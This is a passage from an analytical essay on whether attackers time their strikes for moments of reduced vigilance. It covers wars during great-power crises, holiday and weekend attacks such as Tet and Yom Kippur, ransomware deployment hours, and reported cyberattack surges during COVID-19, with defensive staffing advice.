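A forecaster who knows nothing else about an adversary should therefore start with an attempt rate close to normal, and raise it if the adversary is strongly hostile or the target has many other enemies.

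### When waiting pays

In theory, an attacker has good reason to wait until its victim is doing badly. Bester and Konrad (2003), in *Easy targets and the timing of conflict*, model two rulers who each live off a territory. Each territory's income varies at random from period to period, and the rulers can neither save nor borrow. At the start of every period, each ruler sees the other's income. Either can then start a war, and the winner keeps both territories permanently.

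In the basic version of the model, whoever spends more wins, so the richer ruler can guarantee victory by spending slightly more than the poorer ruler's current income. The prize is worth the same in every period, so the richer ruler waits to attack until the other's income drops below a threshold. In a second version, where spending more only makes victory more likely, the gap between the two incomes can also matter.

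The weaker ruler would pay to be left alone, but in a bad period has little to hand over and cannot make a binding promise about future income or attacks. Bargaining is therefore most likely to fail when one side is weakest.

Bester and Konrad contrast their theory with power transition theory, which predicts war when a weaker state is catching up with a stronger one. If power follows long trends, a declining state has reason to strike before its rival overtakes it. Bester and Konrad instead assume that strength in one period has no bearing on strength in the next, which is closer to what happens in a temporary crisis. They also prove that immediate war is always a possible outcome, because neither ruler gains by holding back if each expects the other to attack at once.

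This model uses income to represent strength, so it doesn't fit a strong but distracted government well. It also assumes the rulers can delay an attack for as long as they like, whereas a real attacker may lose its chance because the police find the weapons, the victim rearms or a new leader cancels the plan.

A simple rule, meant only as an illustration, takes that risk into account. Suppose an adversary can make one attempt, which would succeed with probability p now and with probability q during a crisis. Crises arrive at an average rate of L a year, and the adversary loses the ability to act at a rate of M a year. The chance that a crisis comes before the loss is L/(L + M), so waiting leads to success with probability q × L/(L + M). This is better than attacking now only if:

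q > p × (1 + M/L)

If a suitable crisis comes every two years on average, L is 0.5. A terrorist cell with the police on its trail might have an M of 1, so it can expect to last about a year. A crisis would then come in time in only one case out of three, and it would have to triple the cell's chance of success to make waiting worthwhile. If the cell's chance today is better than one in three, no crisis could justify waiting, since q cannot exceed 1. An army that can keep a plan ready for ten years has an M of 0.1, so a crisis would have to raise its chance of success by only a fifth.

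By this estimate, states can wait much more easily than small groups in hiding. But L should include only the crises that would raise the chance to q. Few crises would triple the chance, so an adversary that needs a tripling has a lower L, which makes the requirement stricter still. An adversary that can try more than once also has less reason to wait, because it can attack immediately and again when a crisis comes.

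The rule assumes that an adversary loses only the opportunity if its attack fails, so it understates the appeal of a crisis to a cautious adversary. Suppose failure would hurt the adversary as much as success would help, so it attacks only if its chance of success is better than even. If that chance is normally 40 percent, it does not attack. A crisis that raises the chance to 60 percent, only one and a half times the normal level, leads to an attempt that would not otherwise have happened.

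### Four cases from 1962 to 2026

In each of these cases the busy party was an outside power that might have helped the victim, as the United States might have helped Hungary in 1956.

China decided in principle to attack India in 1962 before Kennedy learned of the missiles in Cuba, which counts against deliberate timing unless Moscow had tipped Beijing off. The later course of the war doesn't fit deliberate timing well either. An attacker relying on American distraction would have had reason to press on in the last week of October, but Chinese forces paused after their first gains and launched their second offensive in mid-November, more than two weeks after Khrushchev had agreed to remove the missiles. There is no direct evidence of whether China meant to exploit the crisis.

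On 19 September 2023 Azerbaijan attacked Nagorno-Karabakh, a region inside its borders with an Armenian population and its own unrecognised government. The local authorities gave in within about a day, and more than 100,000 people fled to Armenia. Russia, which had invaded Ukraine 19 months earlier, had about 2,000 peacekeepers in the region but did not use them to stop the attack.

Azerbaijan had good grounds to expect that Russia would not stop its September 2023 offensive in Nagorno-Karabakh, because Russia had tolerated a blockade of the only road from the region to Armenia since December 2022. But Azerbaijan had also fought and won a war over the region in autumn 2020, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By 2023 Moscow was also on bad terms with the Armenian prime minister, so it may have been unwilling to help and not just too busy. Opportunistic timing is plausible, but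 the evidence for it is circumstantial, and there is no known record of why Azerbaijan chose September.

In Syria, rebels attacked towards Aleppo on 27 November 2024, and by 8 December President Assad had fled to Moscow. Russian air power had saved him after 2015, but this time Russia sent no large reinforcement, in large part because of its commitment to Ukraine. Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had also fought for Assad, was badly weakened by its war with Israel. The attackers' chance of success had probably risen as a result.

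Hadi al-Bahra, who then led the main opposition coalition abroad, said shortly after the attack began that the rebels had been preparing for a year. According to him, they held back during the wars in Gaza and Lebanon because an attack would have looked bad, and moved once there was a truce in Lebanon. If he is right, the rebels chose their moment by waiting for a nearby crisis to end. Al-Bahra did not command the offensive, so his account is second-hand, and it does not show that the war in Ukraine decided the date.

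The clearest recent example of a busy great power is the United States during its 2026 war with Iran. Montgomery writes in *Simultaneity*, an essay for the Ronald Reagan Institute, that the war had drawn three aircraft carrier groups to the Middle East, essentially all that the United States could deploy. The acting Navy secretary had confirmed that arms for Taiwan were late because American forces needed the munitions against Iran.

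Montgomery describes growing Chinese pressure on Taiwan but no attack timed to the war. The case is useful for a count of crises because histories of surprise attack leave out cases like it, in which the rival was busy and the feared strike had not come. It is still weak evidence, because an invasion of Taiwan is unlikely in any given year.

Of the four, only Syria has testimony from the attackers' side about the choice of date.

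### Planning for a second war

American defence planners take the possibility of a second war seriously, however often one happens. The 2026 National Defense Strategy, which the Pentagon released on 23 January, discusses what it calls the simultaneity problem. Lawfare quotes its warning that opponents "might act together in a coordinated or opportunistic fashion across multiple theaters." Coordination and opportunism call for different precautions. Governments that coordinate their attacks have to communicate, and intelligence services may be able to intercept their messages, but an opportunist can act on public news without contacting anyone.

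*The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares the 2026 strategy with earlier ones. For decades the United States has planned its forces around two conflicts. The new strategy keeps that framework but assigns the second conflict to allies. European countries, for example, are to deal with Russia, with US support. Defense.info's *Restoring Strategic Coherence* quotes the accompanying complaint that allies had cut their defence spending and relied on the United States to protect them.

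Montgomery reads the strategy as an admission that the United States cannot realistically plan to fight two major wars at once. He agrees that allies should do more in the long run, but new spending takes five to ten years to produce usable forces, and American units are leaving Europe before then. He worries that Russia may exploit the gap because it looks temporary. The Stimson Center also doubts the plan will achieve much until allies actually take on more of the burden.

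It can be sensible to prepare for a second war even if adversaries seldom exploit the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a major attack on an ally is 1 percent in a normal year and that an American war elsewhere raises it to 1.5 percent. That would mean an average of one extra attack in 200 such years, but the damage could still be great enough to justify holding missiles in reserve. In Montgomery's view, deterrence requires enough visible strength to convince an adversary that starting the second war would be prohibitively painful, but not the ability to win both wars. In the waiting rule, this means keeping q low, for instance by having munitions already in place.

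Fighting one war may also deter other challengers, who may see a government accept heavy losses and conclude that it would fight again. Choi, de Marchi and colleagues (2025), in *Decisive or Distracted*, set this argument against the idea that other states take advantage of American distraction. They measured how closely 118 countries aligned with China in United Nations votes between 2000 and 2020, and compared this with American involvement in wars, troop deployments and military spending.

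On average, countries moved closer to China when the United States was more heavily committed. This supports distraction over resolve as an explanation, although the estimates are uncertain. The shift came from autocracies and mixed regimes, while established democracies tended to move away from China. The democracies' behaviour might reflect America's reputation for resolve or their loyalty to a partner at war. Such loyalty could also help explain why friendly states started fewer disputes during American wars in Kim and James's data.

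A state risks much less by voting at the United Nations than by attacking, so this evidence applies only loosely to hostile action. The same war can also raise a state's resolve while lowering its capacity, or the reverse. For example, the United States may convince China that it is willing to fight while using up the missiles it would need to do so.

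## Measuring whether attackers prefer holidays and weekends

Weekends and public holidays give a cleaner test of opportunistic timing than wars do. Their dates are known, most organisations have fewer people on duty, and researchers can calculate what share of attacks would fall on them by chance. Unlike in a crisis, defenders also know the dates in advance and can arrange cover.

### Tet and Yom Kippur

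In late January 1968, North Vietnam and its southern allies, the Viet Cong, attacked more than 100 towns and cities in South Vietnam during Tet, the lunar new year. Both sides had announced holiday truces, and about half of the South Vietnamese army was on leave. According to communist accounts written since the war, the attackers chose the date for surprise. Fighters and weapons could also travel among the crowds going home for the holiday.

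Some units attacked a day early, on the night of 29–30 January. The truce was called off, American forces went on alert and South Vietnam recalled its soldiers. Many of those soldiers were in distant villages and could not get back before the main attacks the following night. The attackers got into most of the provincial capitals and lost nearly all of them within days.

Egypt's choice of 6 October 1973 for its attack on Israel is better documented, because Mohamed el-Gamasy, the officer who studied the possible dates, described his reasoning in his memoirs. The tides and currents in the Suez Canal had to suit boats and bridges, and the engineers wanted moonlight for the first half of the night, then darkness. He reasoned that Israel would not expect an attack during Ramadan, when Muslims fast. He also reasoned that calling up reservists would be harder on Yom Kippur, the Jewish day of atonement,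 because Israeli radio and television went off the air.

Saad el-Shazly, the Egyptian chief of staff, recalled that the planners offered their political leaders two periods for the attack, 7–11 September and 5–10 October. The September dates included no major Jewish holiday, so the planners must have thought a holiday was not essential. They had already ruled out most of the year because of the moon and water conditions in the Suez Canal, though Yom Kippur may have decided the day within the October period.

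Yom Kippur may even have been a poor choice. Israel depended on reservists, and on that day nearly all of them were at home or in a synagogue, with the roads empty. Messengers could find them quickly and their vehicles could reach the front without traffic. The same holiday had thinned out the garrison along the canal, so it probably weakened the first hours of the defence and strengthened the next few days, though nobody can say by how much. At Tet the holiday had scattered the defenders across the country, and recalling them was slow. (Israel also misread warnings in 1973, and again before Hamas attacked on another Jewish holiday in October 2023, but a holiday need not be the reason for that.)

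### Famous Sundays

Major attacks have come on weekdays as well as weekends, but hardly anyone remembers the weekday ones by the day of the week. Germany invaded Poland on a Friday, Iraq invaded Kuwait on a Thursday, the attacks of 11 September 2001 came on a Tuesday, and Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on a Thursday. People who believe attackers prefer weekends like to cite three Sunday attacks: Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union the same year, and North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950.

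A count is fair only if the researcher chooses the list of attacks before looking up the weekdays. By chance alone, four or five out of 30 invasions would begin on a Sunday, and there is about a one in eight chance that seven or more would. Only a very strong preference would be detectable in a list that short.

An attack may fall on a Sunday for reasons unrelated to vigilance. The Soviet assault on Hungary on Sunday 4 November 1956 probably came that day only because the troops were ready by then. Japanese planners wanted a Sunday for Pearl Harbor largely because the American fleet usually spent its weekends in harbour, which would have mattered to them even if the fleet had been fully alert.

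### Why ransomware operators might wait

Criminal attacks provide many more cases to study. Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment for the key. Before encrypting anything, the intruders get into the network, find the servers that matter, often copy data to use as a second threat, and try to delete the backups. *Ransomware Rebounds* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2024) reports that in cases the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2023, the median time from entry to encryption was six days. Almost a third of the intruders encrypted files within 48 hours, and one took 116 days.

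The intruders want to go unnoticed until they start locking files. Everybody will notice then, and the damage depends on how fast someone disconnects the machines that still work. Duo quotes a researcher at the security company FireEye who thinks some attackers choose nights, weekends or holidays because they expect a slower response.

Waiting also risks discovery, as it does for an adversary waiting for a crisis, but an attacker can look up a weekend in the calendar and knows how long the wait will be. Suppose the risk of discovery is 10 percent a day (an invented figure). An intruder then has a 95 percent chance of lasting 12 hours, a 73 percent chance of lasting three days and a 2.5 percent chance of lasting five weeks. Waiting is better than encrypting at once only if the chance of success is:

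- 1.05 times as high tonight
- 1.4 times as high on Saturday, three days away
- 40 times as high on a public holiday five weeks away

The daily risk of discovery may be lower than that. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives a median of 14 days before discovery for intrusions of all kinds, including espionage, which would correspond to about 5 percent a day. The holiday would still have to make success nearly six times as likely to justify the wait. We should therefore expect a clear preference for nights, a weaker one for weekends, and little sign of intruders waiting in a network for weeks until Christmas.

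An easier way to time an attack for a holiday is to delay the break-in. *Nowhere, man* (2026), the security company Sophos' yearly study of its own cases, points out that attackers sometimes steal passwords long before anyone uses them. A gang with a working password can wait until a few days before the holiday to use it, and the only risk in waiting is that the victim changes it first.

### What the 52 percent figure means

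The most often quoted figure on holiday attacks comes from Semperis' *Ransomware Holiday Risk Report* (2025), which reported that 52 percent of ransomware attacks in the 12 months before the survey came on a weekend or holiday. A market research firm surveyed 1,500 IT and security professionals for the report in the first half of 2025. Semperis sells software for protecting and restoring the systems that control employees' logins.

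Weekends take up 104 days a year, and about ten public holidays fall on weekdays, so these days make up 31 percent of the year. If 52 percent of attacks fall on them, the daily rate compared with working days is:

(0.52 ÷ 0.31) ÷ (0.48 ÷ 0.69) ≈ 2.4

That would be a strong preference. But the same report also gives the figure as 52 percent of *respondents* who had been targeted, and Semperis' press release gives it as 52 percent of surveyed organisations. Expert Insights' *More Than Half of Ransomware Attacks Hit During Holidays* refers to attacks in its title and organisations in its text.

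The difference matters because a firm that is attacked several times is more likely to be attacked at least once on a weekend or holiday. If each firm suffers two attacks at random times, the share with at least one on a weekend or holiday is 1 − 0.69², or about 53 percent. That is almost exactly the published figure, even though the calculation assumes attackers have no preference for those days.

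Two attacks per firm is realistic. Semperis' 2026 survey questioned 1,200 people at organisations that had suffered at least one successful attack, and Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* that 69 percent had suffered more than one within a year. If those repeat victims had two attacks each and the rest had one, 46 percent of firms would be hit at least once on a weekend or holiday by chance alone. If the repeat victims had three each, the figure would be 56 percent.

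An earlier Semperis survey gives another reason to suspect that the percentages are shares of firms rather than of attacks. According to BetaNews' *Attackers target holidays and weekends to catch enterprises off guard*, 86 percent of attacked organisations in four countries had been targeted on a weekend or holiday. If that were a share of attacks, the daily rate on weekends and holidays would have been more than 13 times the rate on working days, and would have fallen to 2.4 times in the next survey. If it is a share of firms, the percentage could have fallen without attackers changing when they strike. Random timing gives 86 percent with about five attacks per firm and 53 percent with two, and Semperis does report that attacks became less frequent. The second survey also covered more countries, which could account for some of the drop.

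The report does not include the questionnaire, which would settle the matter. Until Semperis publishes the wording, the 52 percent could mean that attackers have no preference for holidays and weekends, a strong one, or anything in between.

The report's other claim about distraction is that 60 percent of attacks followed a "material corporate event" such as a merger, layoffs or a stock market flotation. This claim is more relevant to crises, but weaker. Semperis does not give the share of all firms that went through such an event, so there is no base rate to compare with the 60 percent. Of the respondents who reported an attack after an event, 42 percent said one followed a flotation. That is a quarter of all attacked respondents, although very few companies float in any year. Many may have counted flotations from long ago or ticked every box.

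The survey is more useful on staffing, where respondents are describing their own organisations. Of those with a security operations centre, the team that watches a network for intruders, 78 percent cut its staff by half or more on weekends and holidays, and 6 percent leave it empty. The most common reason was to give employees a decent life outside work (62 percent), and 29 percent had not expected an attack. Attackers can therefore easily find thinly staffed targets at these times. The survey did not measure whether these centres also detect less or respond later.

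### The hour and the day

Security companies that investigate attacks can see from the victim's computers when the encryption began, so they do not depend on anyone's memory. Their figures also need to be compared with a base rate, because 70 percent of all hours fall outside a working week of 8 am to 6 pm, Monday to Friday (50 hours out of 168).

FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, published an early count of ransomware incidents. Dark Reading's *Many Ransomware Attacks Can be Stopped Before They Begin* reports that attackers deployed the ransomware outside office hours in 76 percent of the incidents, not much more than the 70 percent expected by chance. Weekends accounted for 27 percent, slightly less than the 28.6 percent that chance would give.

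| | Outside working hours | Hourly rate compared with working hours | Days of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random timing | 70% | 1.0 | 28.6% on weekends |
| FireEye's early cases, in Dark Reading | 76% | 1.3 | 27% on weekends |
| Mandiant's 2023 cases, in Sadayappan and colleagues | about 75% | 1.3 | More even than in earlier years |
| Sophos' 2026 report | 88% | 3.1 | Almost even, slightly more on Thursdays and Fridays |

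(The hourly rates are calculated from the percentages, on the assumption that Mandiant used the same working hours in 2023 as the other two.)

None of these counts shows a preference for weekends. In Sophos' data, the whole excess comes from weekday nights. If deployments are spread evenly over the seven days, about 83 percent of those on weekdays came at night, compared with the 58 percent expected by chance. This is roughly what we would expect if intruders avoid long waits, since night is never more than half a day away.

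It is unclear why Sophos finds a much stronger effect than Mandiant. In Sophos' cases, 84 percent of the organisations have fewer than 1,000 employees, and small organisations are less likely to have anyone watching at 2 am. Sophos' cases are also more recent, and the effect may have grown over time. *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026), Mandiant's report on 2025 cases, does not break them down by hour or day, so it can't show whether Mandiant's clients have seen the same change.

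Attackers may strike at night because they work in another time zone rather than because defenders are less attentive then. Many ransomware groups are thought to operate from Russia and its neighbours, and morning in Moscow is the middle of the night in New York. Sophos' data on attack times count partly against this explanation. Of 321 attacks of several kinds, 37 percent began between 11 pm and 3 am in the victim's local time, and the four hours with the fewest attacks all fell between 6 am and noon. For an American victim, those four hours are afternoon in Moscow, when someone keeping office hours would still be at work. Separate figures for American and European victims would be a better test, since Moscow is only an hour or two ahead of most of Europe.

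Another explanation is that ransomware has trouble with files that other programs have open, and fewer files are open at night. An attacker would therefore do better at night even against a fully staffed security team. Sadayappan and colleagues describe attackers who ran a tool to unlock open files before encrypting them.

The counts also do not separate attempts from successes. If a defender stops a ransomware gang before it encrypts anything, the attack is not counted as a ransomware deployment, and Sophos classifies some of these failures as data theft. If attackers tried equally often at all hours but defenders caught more of them in the daytime, recorded deployments would still cluster at night because defenders were less vigilant then, even though attackers had not chosen those hours.

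Other kinds of attack are more common during working hours. Maimon, Kamerdze and colleagues (2013), in *Daily Trends and Origin of Computer-Focused Crimes Against a Large University Computer Network*, found that attacks on one American university were most frequent during its official business hours, when people were using the computers. An attack that depends on someone opening an email can succeed only when that person is at work.

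The investigators publish no separate count for public holidays. Some analysts use the websites where gangs name their victims, and Focused Hunts' *Last Week in Threats* (2026) recorded a fall from 303 to 228 postings in the week of Thanksgiving 2026. This is weak evidence about attacks during the holiday, because gangs usually post a victim only after negotiations have failed. Most of the week's postings probably concern attacks from earlier in November or before.

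### The holiday warning of 2021

On 31 August 2021, a few days before the Labor Day weekend, the FBI and CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, issued a joint advisory about ransomware on holidays and weekends. They said that they had no specific intelligence about an attack that weekend. The advisory relied on a run of recent cases, above all three big ones:

- Around the Mother's Day weekend, ransomware led Colonial Pipeline to shut the largest fuel pipeline in the United States. An employee found the ransom note shortly before 5 am on Friday 7 May.
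- Over the Memorial Day weekend, an attack on JBS, the world's largest meat processor, stopped work at its American plants. The company discovered it on Sunday 30 May.
- Before the Fourth of July, attackers used software from the company Kaseya to reach up to 1,500 businesses. They struck around midday, American eastern time, on Friday 2 July.

Only the JBS attack fell on a weekend or holiday. The Kaseya attack began before evening. A Friday attack may still be aimed at the weekend, because the victim then has to find help while its suppliers' offices are closing, and the small rise Sophos saw on Thursdays and Fridays would fit that. A count by date of encryption would miss this preference. A count that includes the eves of holidays must also include them in the base rate, and with Fridays added, weekends and holidays make up about 45 percent of the year.

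The three cases were picked because they came near a holiday, so they cannot show that attackers prefer holidays. They illustrate how much harm an attack can do at such a time, and a warning that has little downside does not need strong evidence. The agencies advised organisations to name security staff who could come in at short notice, keep offline backups and search their networks for intruders before the holiday.

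### Covering the gap

Putting people on duty is the obvious remedy, and the cost depends on which hours they cover. One seat staffed around the clock, at 1,800 working hours per person a year, takes roughly:

| Hours covered | Hours a year | Extra staff |
|---|---|---|
| Ten weekday holidays | 240 | 0.1 |
| Weekends | 2,500 | 1.4 |
| Weekday nights, 6 pm to 8 am | 3,500 | 2.0 |

Holiday cover is cheap, which may be why so much advice concentrates on it. Weekday nights cost the most to cover, but they also have the best evidence of extra attacks. This makes the choice harder than headlines about holiday attacks suggest for a firm that can afford to cover only holidays, weekends or weekday nights. Many firms share the cost by hiring an outside company to watch their network.

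Evidence from Sophos, which sells outside monitoring, suggests that it helps firms discover intruders sooner. Intruders went undetected for a median of two days among Sophos customers with continuous monitoring, compared with five days in cases where the victim called for help. Firms that pay for monitoring probably also take better care of their systems in other ways, so monitoring may not account for the whole difference.

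Keeping staff on call costs less than keeping them at a desk, but someone must have the authority to act. Colonial Pipeline let its staff stop work on their own judgement. About an hour after an employee found the ransom note before dawn, the control room had begun to shut the pipeline, and by 6.10 am all 5,500 miles were closed. The response was fast but expensive. The pipeline stayed shut for days and filling stations across the south-east ran out of petrol, although the ransomware had reached only the company's office systems. Companies that grant such authority should decide in advance which systems a night supervisor may switch off alone and which require a phone call first.

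Security software can automatically cut a computer off from the network as soon as it starts to behave as if ransomware were running, without waiting for a person to respond, and it works as fast at 3 am as at noon. But it sometimes cuts off a healthy machine, which at a hospital or a factory may do more harm than an hour's delay. It also protects only the machines that have it, and Sophos found unprotected systems in 29 percent of its cases. Sadayappan and colleagues found that attackers consistently tampered with security controls before encrypting, so an alert that the software has stopped reporting should wake someone up.

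Many companies also freeze changes to their systems before a holiday. This mainly prevents accidents, which leaves on-call staff with fewer alarms to sort through, but there is no good evidence that it stops attacks. A freeze delays security updates too. A two-week delay hardly matters for most flaws, since in the cases where Sophos could identify the flaw, attackers used it a median of 322 days after the fix came out. But a freeze needs an exception for urgent flaws. In Thanksgiving week 2026, according to Focused Hunts, CISA added 18 flaws to its list of those already under attack, and the three-day repair deadline had passed for seven of them by the end of the week.

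Searching for intruders before a holiday, as the FBI and CISA recommended, has the best chance of making the holiday safer without extra staff on duty. The median time between entry and encryption is six days, so many of the gangs that will strike over a long weekend are already inside the network on the Wednesday before. A search that day will still miss the third or so who encrypt within 48 hours of entry, and stopping those who break in on Friday night will depend on the firm's holiday cover.

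## Reading a reported surge: cyberattacks during COVID-19

COVID-19 disrupted most of the world's organisations for months, whereas a long weekend leaves an organisation short of staff for three days. By April 2020, police forces, technology companies and international bodies were reporting a surge in cyberattacks. If attackers take advantage of distracted defenders, they should have done so during those months.

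Most of the figures were probably accurate, but they measured less than the headlines implied. How much less depends on what each publisher counted, out of what total, how much of the internet it could see, and which earlier period it used for comparison.

### The alarming figures

On 23 April 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO, 2020) reported a fivefold increase in cyberattacks in the headline of a news release. According to The Free Press Journal's *WHO reports fivefold increase in cyber attacks* (2020), the increase was in attacks on WHO itself, compared with the same period of 2019, although the headline sounds like a global count. Few organisations were in the news more that spring, so WHO's experience was a poor guide to anyone else's.

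The FBI's figure covered the whole country, but it counted only complaints. The Washington Times (2020) reported on 16 April that people were sending the bureau 3,000 to 4,000 complaints of internet crime a day, up from about 1,000. By the end of the year the FBI had received 791,790 complaints, 69 percent more than in 2019 (The Washington Times, 2021). Only 28,500 of them, or 3.6 percent, related to COVID-19. Even if the pandemic caused all of those crimes, they make up less than a tenth of the increase. The pandemic may have caused many of the others too, for instance by driving shoppers online, but the number of COVID-related complaints can't show that.

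The choice of baseline also matters. Engadget puts the 2019 total at 467,361 complaints, or about 1,280 a day, so "about 1,000" was on the low side. The 2020 average was about 2,160 a day, 1.7 times the 2019 level, so the tripling applies to the spring, not the whole year. Complaints had also grown by a third between 2018 and 2019. The same growth rate would have brought the 2020 total to about 620,000, and the actual total was 28 percent higher.

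In August, INTERPOL (2020) reported an "alarming rate of cyberattacks". Between January and April, one of its private partners had detected 907,000 spam messages, 737 malware incidents and 48,000 malicious web addresses, all related to COVID-19. But Google's *Protecting businesses against cyber threats during COVID-19 and beyond*, from April, mentions more than 240 million COVID-related spam messages a day. At that rate, Google was filtering as many messages in six minutes as INTERPOL's partner had detected in four months. Both counts mostly reflect how much of the world's email each company handles.

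Google also reported 18 million COVID-related emails a day that carried malware or attempted phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files). It was blocking more than 99.9 percent of such emails, so almost none of the 18 million reached anyone. There were no COVID-19 scams in 2019, so any count of them was bound to rise from zero.

### New lures from the same attackers

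Microsoft reviewed the months up to the end of May 2020 and compared pandemic-themed attacks with everything else it detected. It dates the first active campaigns to 11 February, when WHO named the disease. Themed attacks rose elevenfold in the following week and peaked in the first half of March. But they stayed below 2 percent of the attacks Microsoft saw each month, and malware detections worldwide hardly changed.

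Themed attacks could rise elevenfold without a general surge because they were so rare to begin with. Suppose they went from about 0.2 to 2 in every 100 attacks. If the additional themed attacks all came on top of the usual ones, the total would rise by less than 2 percent. If attackers had only rewritten emails they were going to send anyway, the total would not rise. Microsoft concluded that known attackers were using their existing malware and infrastructure with new lures. In an April post, its security team had already described this as "a changing of lures, not a surge in attacks" and counted roughly 60,000 themed messages a day among millions.

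The share could have been larger at Google, which was blocking more than 100 million phishing emails a day. The 18 million it described as related to COVID-19 could have been as much as 18 percent. The companies may have counted differently, since Microsoft's 60,000 were messages with COVID-related malicious attachments or links, while Google did not define "related". But Google also described many of the threats as existing campaigns with updated wording.

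Attackers working for governments showed the same pattern. Google's *Findings on COVID-19 and online security threats* describes more than a dozen such groups using the virus as bait, but their total phishing in March was slightly lower than in January and February. Google suggested that lockdowns might be slowing the attackers down too. On 8 April, CISA (2020) and its British counterpart also said they were not seeing an overall increase in cybercrime.

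These figures all measure the attempt rate, so they don't show whether each attempt was more likely to succeed. Microsoft's April post reports that phishing was succeeding more often because people under stress were clicking without looking. It gives no success rate, but if it is right, the same number of attacks did more damage, as one would expect in a window of reduced vigilance. The less vigilant people would have been ordinary email users. Microsoft describes security staff as working round the clock, and from April it saw companies greatly increase their phishing training, which should have made attacks less likely to succeed again.

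### Scams that followed the news

In *Cyber Security in the Age of COVID-19*, Lallie, Shepherd and colleagues (2020) plotted 43 attacks from the first three months of 2020 on a timeline alongside outbreaks, lockdowns and government announcements. Of these attacks, 37 involved phishing. Among the British scams they examined in more detail, a text message about a fine for breaking lockdown came two or four days after the lockdown announcement (the paper gives both dates), and a fake job-retention email came two days after the government announced the real scheme.

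The collection can't show whether attacks became more common, because Lallie and colleagues searched for names of the virus together with words for cyberattack. An ordinary attack in March 2020 would not have come up. They filled only the cell of the four-cell table where crisis and attack coincide.

The short delays are also weaker evidence than they seem. The study lists British announcements on 11, 19, 23, 24 and 25 March, so 11 of the 21 days from 11 to 31 March were announcement days or came no more than two days after one. A scam sent on a random day in that period would have had about an even chance of seeming to follow an announcement quickly. The wording of the scams is better evidence than their dates. The free school meals text, for example, imitated a scheme that the government had announced five days earlier.

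Other scams don't fit as well. A council tax scam came seven weeks after the relief it imitated, and a text offering a £250 "goodwill payment" matched no announcement. Lallie and colleagues call the overall link a loose correlation, which seems right. It suggests that scammers read the news when choosing a story, which they also do in calm times.

### What victims reported

Kemp, Buil-Gil and colleagues (2021), in *Empty Streets, Busy Internet*, used a better baseline than "normal" or "last year". They took monthly reports to Action Fraud, the UK's national reporting centre, starting in April 2017, and fitted a model that predicts each month from the ones before. The model accounts for growth that was already under way and gives a range that should contain 95 percent of future values if nothing unusual happens.

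Reported cybercrime, such as hacking and computer viruses, was well above this range in March, April and May 2020 and returned to it in June. Reported fraud was above its range in May and June and returned to it in July. So reports did rise, but only briefly. *Recorded Cybercrime and Fraud Trends in UK during COVID-19* (Buil-Gil, Moneva and colleagues, 2020), an earlier bulletin on the same kind of data, traces much of the cybercrime spike to a fivefold increase in one category, hacking with extortion. A few mass mailings could produce such an increase.

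Comparisons with the previous year look more dramatic. Horgan, Collier and colleagues, in *Reterritorialising the policing of cybercrime in the post-COVID-19 era*, cite Scottish police figures in which fraud was 38 percent higher in April 2020 and 72 percent higher in May than in the same months of 2019. Some of that increase would have happened anyway if fraud was already growing, and the figures include fraud that didn't involve computers.

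The British spike came entirely from individuals. Cybercrime reports from organisations stayed within the expected range, which may be why the two security agencies saw no increase in April while Action Fraud did. It also contradicts INTERPOL's assessment that criminals were moving from individuals and small businesses to large organisations. Kemp and colleagues offer three possible explanations:

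- Many businesses had closed, so there was less to attack.
- Organisations in disarray failed to notice attacks and so did not report them.
- Staff were working on their own laptops, so some attacks hit them as private individuals.

The second explanation is a problem for anyone measuring vigilance by counting reports. A distracted defender detects less, so the count can fall while the danger rises. Kemp and colleagues point to a possible sign of this in organisations' reports of online shopping fraud, which rose sharply in June and July, perhaps because IT departments were working through a backlog.

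People at home may also have had more time to report crimes, which would raise the count of individual victims. Surveying people directly avoids this problem. Kemp and colleagues cite a survey in which Hawdon and others found little change in cybercrime victimisation, although its "before" and "during" questions covered overlapping periods.

### The market for petty cybercrime

Vu, Hughes and colleagues at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre could study offenders as well as victims. In *Turning Up the Dial*, they analysed 188,236 contracts made between users of Hack Forums, a large underground website, from June 2018 to June 2020. New contracts had declined to about 8,000 a month by early 2020. They jumped to more than 13,000 in April 2020, then fell again. The April figure was slightly above a peak in April 2019, which followed a rule making contracts compulsory.

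Most of the contracts were for exchanging currency, such as PayPal balances for Bitcoin, so they measure activity on the site, not attacks. The kinds of deals and users stayed much the same, and the established traders gained most. Vu and colleagues describe the effect as a stimulus rather than a transformation. Based on forum posts, they attribute it to bored teenagers who were out of school and older users who had lost their jobs or had government stimulus cheques to spend.

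The Centre also tracked denial-of-service attacks, which flood a computer with traffic to knock it offline. Anyone can buy one cheaply, and many buyers use them against opponents in online games. The University of Cambridge reported a threefold increase, but its figures, from about 12,000 a day to nearly 30,000, show a factor of about 2.5. *UK sees huge rise in site-crippling DDoS attacks due to coronavirus*, from Tom's Guide, quotes a 62 percent rise from Netscout, a company that sells protection against these attacks. Netscout counted attacks in the UK and compared them with the previous year, so both figures can be right.

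### Distracted defenders, exposed targets or idle offenders

Criminologists often explain crime as what happens when a motivated offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. Horgan and colleagues apply this theory to the pandemic, which could have affected the offender, the target and the guardian, though only the guardian's absence is a window of reduced vigilance.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
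|---|---|---|
| Distracted defenders | More successful attacks on organisations, slower detection | Organisations' cybercrime reports stayed in the normal range; some attacks may have gone unnoticed |
| More exposed targets | Crime rises or falls with the activity it preys on | Online shopping fraud rose with online sales; ticket fraud almost vanished |
| More idle offenders | More cheap attacks that need little skill | Denial-of-service attacks rose 2.5 times; forum trade jumped in April |

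Ticket fraud is the most useful case for telling these explanations apart. Kemp and colleagues found that reports of it fell close to zero because cinemas had closed and few people were flying. If the surge had come from fraudsters having more time or the police being occupied with other work, ticket fraud should have risen too. Online sales rose by 46.8 percent between February and April 2020, and online shopping fraud rose with them. For consumer fraud, the data therefore favour the explanation that more targets were exposed.

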